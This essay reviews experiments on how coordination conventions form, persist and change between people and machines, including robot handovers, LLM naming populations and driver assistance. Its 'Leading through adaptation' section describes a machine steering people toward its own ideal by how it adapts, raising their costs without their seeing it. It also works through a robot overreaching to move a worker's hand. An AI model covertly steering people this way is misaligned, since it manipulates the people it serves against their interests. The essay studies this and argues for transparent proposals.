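An arbitrary convention can suit one person better than another. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) measured how much this matters among 288 people in Istanbul in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose different letters, the player who chose A gets M and the other gets a smaller amount, n. If they choose the same letter, both get nothing. The computer randomly suggested A to one player and B to the other, so both had an equal chance of getting the better suggestion, but following the suggestions always left one player with less.

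Players followed the favourable suggestion between 87% and 94% of the time. How often they followed the unfavourable one depended on the payoffs.

| Payoff for A (M) | Payoff for B (n) | n/(M − n) | Players who followed a suggestion to choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 47% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.17 | 58% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 13 | 7 | 1.17 | 79% |
| 10 | 7 | 2.33 | 84% |

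The third column comes from a simple model of envy. Suppose a player loses α units of satisfaction for every unit by which the partner is ahead. If the partner follows the suggestion, choosing B is worth

n − α(M − n),

while choosing A gives both players nothing. The player should therefore obey only if α is at most n/(M − n). People differ in how much they dislike being behind, so a higher threshold should mean that more of them obey, and the six games fall in exactly the predicted order.

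Envy may not be the only reason for disobeying. In the game with payoffs of 13 and 1, about 8% of players who received the favourable suggestion didn't follow it. A player who disobeyed an unfavourable suggestion therefore had the same chance of getting 13, for an average payoff of about 1.1, compared with 0.9 for obeying. Disobeying also had the higher average payoff in the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, but not in the other four.

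Unequal payoffs still seem to weaken suggestions less than they weaken salient labels. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, labels lost their advantage when payoffs differed by ten cents. Here, most players accepted a suggestion that left them six points behind, even when it earned them only one point.

Asking for a suggestion may make people more willing to follow it. In the last nine rounds, one player in each pair could decide whether the computer would make suggestions, and chose to have them 78% of the time. Players then followed unfavourable suggestions more often than in earlier rounds in every game. In the game with payoffs of 7 and 1, for example, the rate rose from 58% to 81%. But these rounds always came last, so practice could also explain the increase.

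### Messages with no prior meaning

A robot might use a light or a tone instead of words. In theory, any signal that both players can perceive works equally well, as long as they interpret it the same way. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2016) tested this with 214 students in Hong Kong. Each pair had to match on X or Y. One player earned 9 if both chose X and 3 if both chose Y, and the other earned the reverse. Before each of 60 rounds, the computer announced either X or Y to some pairs, and either @ or # to others. It chose each announcement at random and never suggested that the players use it.

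| Announcement | Matches with changing partners, all rounds | Matches with changing partners, last ten rounds | Matches with a fixed partner, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| @ or # | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| None | 55% | 60% | 87% |

When partners changed, naming the action made coordination almost perfect by the end, while the meaningless symbols made no significant difference overall. Some groups did learn to use the symbols, and one matched in all of the last ten rounds. But different groups gave the symbols different meanings, so a player who moved between groups could have misread them. The symbols helped only once a group had a convention for interpreting them, and the light in the game with the cat and the dog has the same problem.

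The announcements made no significant difference when people kept the same partner. Many pairs ignored the computer and alternated between X and Y each round. This fits the workbench calculation, in which proposing a convention helps most when the partner is a stranger.

The unequal payoffs of 9 and 3 did little to stop people from following the announcements, although based on the Istanbul experiment, one would expect at least a third of the disadvantaged players to disobey. The Hong Kong players had many more rounds to learn that following the announcement worked. Both players also saw the same letter and had to choose the same action, which may have been easier to understand.

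### Leading through adaptation

A machine can also influence people without making any announcement, through how quickly it responds to them. A made-up example shows how. Suppose a person holds a tool at distance h from the centre of the bench and the robot reaches to distance m. The person would like h to be 4 but dislikes it when the robot reaches far out, so their cost is

(h − 4)² + m².

The robot's objective is to match the position of the person's hand, so its best response is m = h. If the robot moves very slowly, the person treats m as fixed and chooses h = 4. The robot eventually reaches 4 too, which gives the game's ordinary equilibrium, where the person's cost is 16. If the robot follows instantly, the person notices that m always equals h and minimises (h − 4)² + h². The person then chooses h = 2, which reduces the cost to 8. This outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium with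 the human as leader.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports this shift in an experiment with 20 people. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the position of the mouse or finger and on a machine's action, which participants couldn't see. The machine repeatedly adjusted its action to do better on its own objective. People ended up near the ordinary equilibrium when the machine adapted slowly, and near the one in which the human leads when it adapted quickly. The bar was shorter with the fast machine.

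In a second experiment with 20 other people, the machine estimated how each person responded to it and chose its best reply. This also shifted the outcome in people's favour and left the machine worse off. In a third experiment, with another 20 people, the machine tried slightly different rules for responding to the person, measured its own cost under each, and kept moving towards the rules that lowered it. This instead brought the outcome close to the machine's ideal and raised people's costs.

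The bench example shows how such steering works. If the robot reaches L times as far as the person, the person's best position is

h = 4/(1 + L²).

This is 2 when L = 1 and 0.8 when L = 2. A robot whose goal is to bring the person's hand close to the centre can therefore do so by overreaching, which raises the person's cost from 8 to 12.8. The person is responding as well as possible to a rule the robot chose, and the robot never has to learn what the person wants.

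The information people see also affects the outcome. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment online, with 30 people in each version. Some participants saw only their current cost, while others saw a map of what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed still. Faster adaptation again moved people towards the outcome in which the human leads, but the map moved them back towards the ordinary equilibrium.

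The map is misleading when the machine moves quickly. Suppose the person and the robot in the example are both at 2, so the person's cost is 8. A map that assumes the robot will stay there shows a cost of 5 at position 3. But if the person moves to 3, the robot follows and the cost rises to 10.

In these experiments, the human's and the machine's interests partly conflicted, and each game had a continuous range of actions instead of a few equally good matches. Still, the results suggest that how quickly a robot adapts can determine who leads. A robot that moves to the worker's side at once lets the worker choose the convention, while one that keeps to its own side leaves the worker to adapt. Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment is a reason to prefer spoken proposals when people's interests are at stake. Its participants couldn't see what the machine was doing, whereas a worker who hears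 "I'll use the right" can object.

### The missing trial

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 has measured how many people follow an AI system's proposed convention when they are indifferent between the options. The closest trials used Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying robot, Guan and colleagues' written kitchen plans, and Biswas and colleagues' agent that leads by picking up an ingredient. In the robot trial, one direction was better than the other. The other two trials measured team performance, which depends on much more than whether people accept a proposal.

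Two studies address related questions. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) tested an AI system with 24 people in groups of three, but the system learned norms instead of proposing them. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a game in which two people tried to pick the same item, such as a planet, from a list. ChatGPT sometimes chose for one of them but didn't send the other a proposal.

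A trial could settle the matter with the equal version of Crawford and colleagues' game, where both players earn $5 for matching on X or Y and 76% of people choose X without any message. The researchers would pair each participant with an AI system and assign the pair at random to one of four conditions:

- the AI system sends no message
- it says which letter it will choose
- it says the same, and the participant learns that its maker earns money from that letter
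- a human partner sends the message instead.

The program should propose a letter at random and then choose that letter. Proposals of Y would be the most informative, because only about a quarter of people choose Y without a proposal. If nearly everyone chose Y after hearing "I'll choose Y", the proposal would clearly have worked.

The trial would need to be larger than Kuang and colleagues' experiment, which had 32 people in each of its main groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 63% and 81%, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to receive a proposal of Y. If people follow a proposal so readily when doing so has no downside that the true figures are 90% and 95%, researchers would need about 435 in each group.

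The same trial could measure how often people who agree to a proposal would have preferred something else. The researchers could privately offer half the participants a few extra cents for matching on the letter that the AI system doesn't propose. The system would then invite objections before anyone chose. Participants who stayed silent and followed the proposal would be giving up the extra money to avoid a mismatch or an argument. The proportion who did so would show how reliably a robot could take a worker's "fine by me" to mean that the worker has no preference.

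## How conventions form, persist and change

A worker who accepts a robot's suggestion to pass tools on the right may still be doing so a year later, and newcomers may have copied the habit. The robot's choice of side hardly matters if people drift easily between equally good conventions, but if first choices tend to last, it also affects people who never heard the suggestion.

### From a lucky match to a precedent

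Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out how two players with identical preferences should play a repeated coordination game when they are unsure how their partner will choose among several equilibria. The players can use a precedent, a combination of choices that worked before, as a focal point. At the bench, the person and the robot would each pick a side at random until they matched, then keep to that side. They would miss once on average before matching, as in the comparison with Boutilier's counting rule. Half of all pairs match in the first round, three-quarters by the second and seven-eighths by the third.

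A third slot on the bench would help the person and the robot match sooner on average. Suppose the person picks slot A and the robot picks slot C. Both can see that B is the only unused slot, so both choose it next. The pair always matches by the second round, and the average is ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 2, or about 1.7 rounds. For a single handover, three slots are worse than two, because the chance of an immediate match falls from a half to a third. With four slots, a miss leaves two unused ones, and neither stands out.

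People don't always find such rules. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) reports that people learned optimally in repeated games when the task was simple and they had little information to process. Irrelevant information and complexity hindered learning, even when only one strategy was optimal.

Players also have to interpret a precedent. In Treutlein and colleagues' two-round lever game, a pair that has matched would do equally well by repeating or by switching together. Goyal and Janssen (1996) describe the same tie in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* and argue that more data can't remove it, because any finite record fits countless rules about what comes next.

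Goyal and Janssen make the same objection to Bayesian learning, which depends on what the learner considers possible at the start. Suppose the robot believes that the worker will go right for some number of rounds and then left forever, with probability ⅔ for no rounds on the right, 2/9 for one, 2/27 for two, and so on. However many times the worker goes right, the robot still assigns a probability of ⅔ to a switch in the next round, so it goes left and fails to match the worker every time. If it had assigned just 1% to "the worker always goes right" and scaled down the rest, it would have started going right after four rounds. Goyal and Janssen conclude that people need some shared conventions before they can learn new ones. For a robot, the designer fills this need by giving simple habits a reasonable starting probability.

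Most people repeat what worked. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey had pairs search for compatible "platforms". Each player had two platforms, and the pair had no shared names for them. Players chose their own probability of switching. After a match, the average probability was close to zero, but a minority kept switching some of the time. These players tended to score lower on a test of reflective thinking, and they switched less as they gained experience. When switching cost money, players who had failed to match switched less often, since each preferred the other to pay.

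The way a match broke sometimes helped a pair coordinate again. If one player had left a working combination, the two players had different histories, and Ballard and Boosey found some evidence that pairs used this difference to decide who should move. Similarly, a robot that drifts from an agreed side could be the one that moves back.

### Rare mistakes in a whole workshop

In a larger group, people can learn a convention without explicitly agreeing on one. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models players who respond as well as they can to incomplete information about others' past actions and occasionally make mistakes. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar model the same year in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*.

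A simplified version shows how mistakes can overturn a convention. Five workers see how many of them used each side yesterday, and each goes to the side that would have done best against that tally. Each worker also slips and uses the other side with probability ε. Everyone starts on the right. One or two slips have no lasting effect, but if three workers slip on the same day, the left has a majority and everyone switches. The probability of at least three slips is

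10ε³(1 − ε)² + 5ε⁴(1 − ε) + ε⁵.

With ε = 5%, this is about 0.12%, so the workshop changes sides roughly once every 860 working days.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that someone rearranges the bench so that a successful handover on the left is worth 1.3 instead of 1. A worker should then go left if the share f of others going left satisfies 1.3f > 1 − f, or f above 43.5%. The table compares workshops of two sizes at the same error rate.

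| Workers | Value of a match on the left | Slips needed to leave the right | Slips needed to leave the left | Average wait before leaving the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 860 days |
| 25 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 28 billion days |
| 5 | 1.3 | 3 | 3 | 860 days |
| 25 | 1.3 | 11 | 15 | 88 million days |

The last row illustrates the main result of both papers. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends almost all of its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave. Young calls such a convention stochastically stable. According to *The Evolution of Conventions*, this is essentially the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two options.

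When the two sides are exactly equal, leaving either one takes the same number of slips, so the theory predicts that each convention will hold for half of the very long run. But 28 billion days is about 76 million years, so people in a large workshop will keep whichever side they started with for any period that matters to them. Even the better side in the last row would take about 240,000 years to become the convention by accident, though a single announcement could move everyone to it the next day.

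These predictions also depend on where mistakes come from. Suppose the five workers value both sides equally but, because most are right-handed, slip 10% of the time when the convention is left and 5% when it is right. The left convention is then about seven times as likely to break down as the right one, and in the long run the workshop spends 88% of its time on the right. An observer could therefore mistake a bias in people's errors for a preference between outcomes.

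### Conventions among people who meet in pairs

*The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015) describes an experiment in which conventions formed in online groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a photograph of a face and independently typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. No one could see the whole group or had any reason to care which name became the convention.

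When people met only a few fixed neighbours, different parts of the group settled on different names, but when anyone could meet anyone else, the whole group converged on one. An assistant that talks to everyone might similarly lead workshops to adopt the same customs when they would otherwise have kept their own.

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues then studied how an established name could be replaced. Once a group had a convention, the researchers added confederates who always used a different name. The confederates had little effect when they made up less than about a quarter of the group. At around a quarter or more, they got most of the others to switch.

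Why would a quarter be enough, when three-quarters of partners still follow the old convention? One reason is that people judge from a few recent encounters. Suppose each worker goes to the side that most of their last three partners used, and a share m of partners are robots that always go left. If x is the share of all reaches that go left, then at least two of three partners went left with probability 3x² − 2x³. In a large workshop, x settles where

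x = m + (1 − m)(3x² − 2x³).

With 10% robots, the share of everyone going left, x, starts low and settles at one-sixth, so nearly all the workers still go right. Once the share of robots, m, passes 1/9, or about 11%, the only solution left is x = 1, so everybody ends up going left. The threshold is about 17% with a memory of five partners, and it approaches a half as memory lengthens. The threshold of about a quarter in real groups is within this range.

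A robot that never changes sides acts like one of the confederates. One such robot among twenty workers would probably have little influence, but seven would make up about a quarter of the group and could help overturn its custom. A fleet that yields to each worker's habit wouldn't have this effect. Designers who want robots to follow existing customs should therefore check how the whole fleet behaves.

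### How strongly precedent holds

Groups often keep doing what they did before, but not necessarily because they did it before. *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?* (Al-Ubaydli, 2011) tested whether precedent affects later choices by choosing some groups' precedents at random. Seven players each chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid more if most of the group chose it. After two rounds, the experimenter removed one player and split the rest into two groups of three for a final round.

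In all-human groups, precedent seemed to determine the outcome. All six of the smaller groups with a good precedent stayed with the good outcome, and all six with a bad precedent stayed with the bad one. In the other sessions, four of the seven players were computers randomly set to one option for both rounds. The computers then left, and the three people played on alone. All nine groups with a good precedent kept it, but only three of the ten with a bad precedent did. The effect of precedent was therefore 30 percentage points, compared with 100 in the smaller all-human groups, and with so few groups it was only weakly significant (p = 0.08).

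Part of the difference came from the players' attitudes to risk. Cautious people were more likely to choose the safe option at the start and had the same reason to choose it later. Similarly, a workshop may have passed tools on the right for ten years because its workers were right-handed throughout. The experiment can't show how long a precedent lasts between equal options, because these groups could move to a better outcome. The players also knew that computers had set the precedent, which may have made it easier to ignore.

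A precedent can also become worse over time. In *Balancing precedent and mutual benefit in human coordination*, 510 people made 30,420 choices in coordination problems where an established solution gradually became less efficient. Individuals and pairs moved to new solutions by weighing the reliability of the old one against the possible gain from changing.

The rearranged bench has the same trade-off. If matching on the left is worth 1.3, a worker should leave the right only if they are more than 43.5% sure their partner will leave too. If it were worth 3, the threshold would fall to 25%. Two people can both know the left is better and still stay on the right because neither expects the other to move. A robot that says "The left is easier now, so I'll switch tomorrow" removes that doubt for its own partner.

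### Conventions among language models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeated the naming experiment with artificial agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Language models met in random pairs, picked a name from a list, and remembered only a few recent meetings. They gained points for matching and lost points for mismatching. Populations of copies of the same model settled on a shared name without being told to form a convention. Committed minorities could overturn that name, but how large the minority had to be varied a lot between models.

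Some populations consistently favoured one name even when individual models had shown no preference for it at first. This can happen if agents respond differently to a mismatch depending on which name they picked. For example, two agents pick A or B with equal probability. If their choices differ, the one that picked A switches with probability 0.6, while the one that picked B switches with probability 0.4. In the next round they match on B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, match on A with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and otherwise differ again. Pairs that start with different choices therefore end on B 69% of the time, and all pairs together end on B about 60% of the time. Testing only the agents' first choices would reveal no bias, so a company that wants its assistants to be neutral between conventions would have to test them in groups.

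Other research suggests that models can have trouble settling on a convention at all. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game called Group Binary Search. Each member of a group submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. Members can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they learn whether the total was too high or too low and, in some versions, by how much. Many combinations work equally well, so two players with a target of 60 can submit 20 and 40 or 30 and 30.

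Maini and colleagues compared models with data from earlier human groups of 2 to 17 people. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to solve the game when players learned the size of the error, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

| Group size | People | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
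| 4–7 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 13.7 |
| 10–17 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

People were sometimes slower than the models. In small groups told only "too high" or "too low", people took 9.3 rounds, compared with 6.7 for the DeepSeek model. But people improved over successive games, while most models improved little or not at all.

When the total was 20 too high, human groups lowered their total by about 15 on average and model groups by about 28, so the models overshot. People changed their numbers less often as their group neared the target. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept one number for an entire game, which left fewer players to adjust, whereas no model did this in any game.

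Sticking with a choice has the same benefit at the workbench, where a pair coordinates more reliably if only one partner adapts. Models may also be able to learn this habit. Maini and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its number if it gave a coherent reason, and it switched less. All the models in the main comparison date from 2024 or 2025, and no group mixed people with models. Chirra and colleagues' newer coding agents kept to conventions well in Overcooked, but they ran finished programs instead of making a new decision each round.

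### When machine assistance removes the need to give way

People also have conventions about taking turns. On a narrow road, two drivers who meet every day can alternate giving way, and it makes little difference who starts. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, studied how driver assistance affects this convention. They had 300 people drive small robot cars over the internet. The two drivers in each pair approached each other on a single-lane road ten times, and each earned more by arriving sooner. Swerving off the road cut a car's speed by 75%.

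Some cars braked automatically before a collision, some steered off the road automatically, some did both and some did neither. Half the pairs could send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers were taking turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
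| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers time to see what the other driver would do, while automatic steering changed the payoffs. Let b be the benefit of an unobstructed drive and c the loss from swerving. Drivers who take turns giving way average b − c/2 each, while two who both drive straight on normally crash and get nothing. With automatic steering, if both drive straight on, the cars swerve at the last moment and each driver gets b minus a loss no larger than c. Driving straight on is then never worse than giving way, so drivers had no reason to form a convention.

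They also earned more with messages, at 65 cents a round compared with 56 cents for manual driving, despite the loss of turn-taking. But people were more satisfied with partners who had given way to them, whatever they earned.

In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They didn't give way significantly more often once they had to steer for themselves. Pairs who switched from manual to automatic steering adapted quickly. With so few pairs and rounds, the test may have missed a slow recovery, but it suggests that people don't immediately rebuild a convention after losing the automation that made it unnecessary.

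In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism in a Coordination Experiment*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared real robot cars with virtual ones in a study of 240 people. Drivers of the real cars communicated more and took turns more often, but this difference faded when the cars steered themselves.

Something similar could happen at a bench where the robot adapts too well. If the robot can catch a tool on whichever side the worker offers it, the worker has no need to keep to one side. The worker may then fumble more handoffs to a human colleague, who can't react as fast.

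### One assistant in many workshops

Suppose a single company supplies the robots for a thousand workshops and every robot proposes the right-hand side. Workers who move between workshops would no longer need to relearn the side. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) illustrates the inconvenience of separate conventions with an example from Australian railways. New South Wales and Victoria had used different rail gauges until recently, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch.

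The benefit at a workbench is much smaller. If each workshop had picked its side at random, a worker who moved would find the other convention half the time. A worker who adapts after one miss would lose half a handover per move on average. For someone who moves once a year, a universal convention would therefore save an average of half a handover out of 5,000 a year.

Suppose the right has a hidden disadvantage, such as a slow strain on the shoulder, that lowers the value of each handover by 1%. The company didn't know this when it chose, so it had an even chance of picking the worse side for everyone. Workshops that chose independently would also have put half of all workers on the worse side. Either way, the expected loss is half of 1% of 5,000 handovers, or 25 a year for each worker. But if both conventions are in use, someone can compare injuries on the two sides, and the workshops on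 the worse side can change. If everyone uses the right, no one can make that comparison, and the workers may go on losing 50 times what the universal convention saves each year.

In road traffic, strangers meet every few seconds and a failure to coordinate can kill, so having a single rule within a country matters far more than the information gained from having two.

A shared assistant could also make change easier. In the model with 25 workers, moving to the better side took 11 slips on the same day, but an assistant that everyone hears can announce a date to switch. Sweden used a set date, 3 September 1967, to move its traffic from the left to the right. The company would first have to notice that people's needs had changed, which would be hard if its data came mostly from workers following its own robots' proposals.

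The company could avoid much of this by randomly assigning each workshop a side, left or right, for its robots to propose. Colleagues within a workshop would still coordinate, and the company could measure whether either side was better. Because chance had set each precedent, as in Al-Ubaydli's experiment, the company could also see how many workshops later changed sides on their own. Workers who moved between workshops would sometimes miss their first handover.
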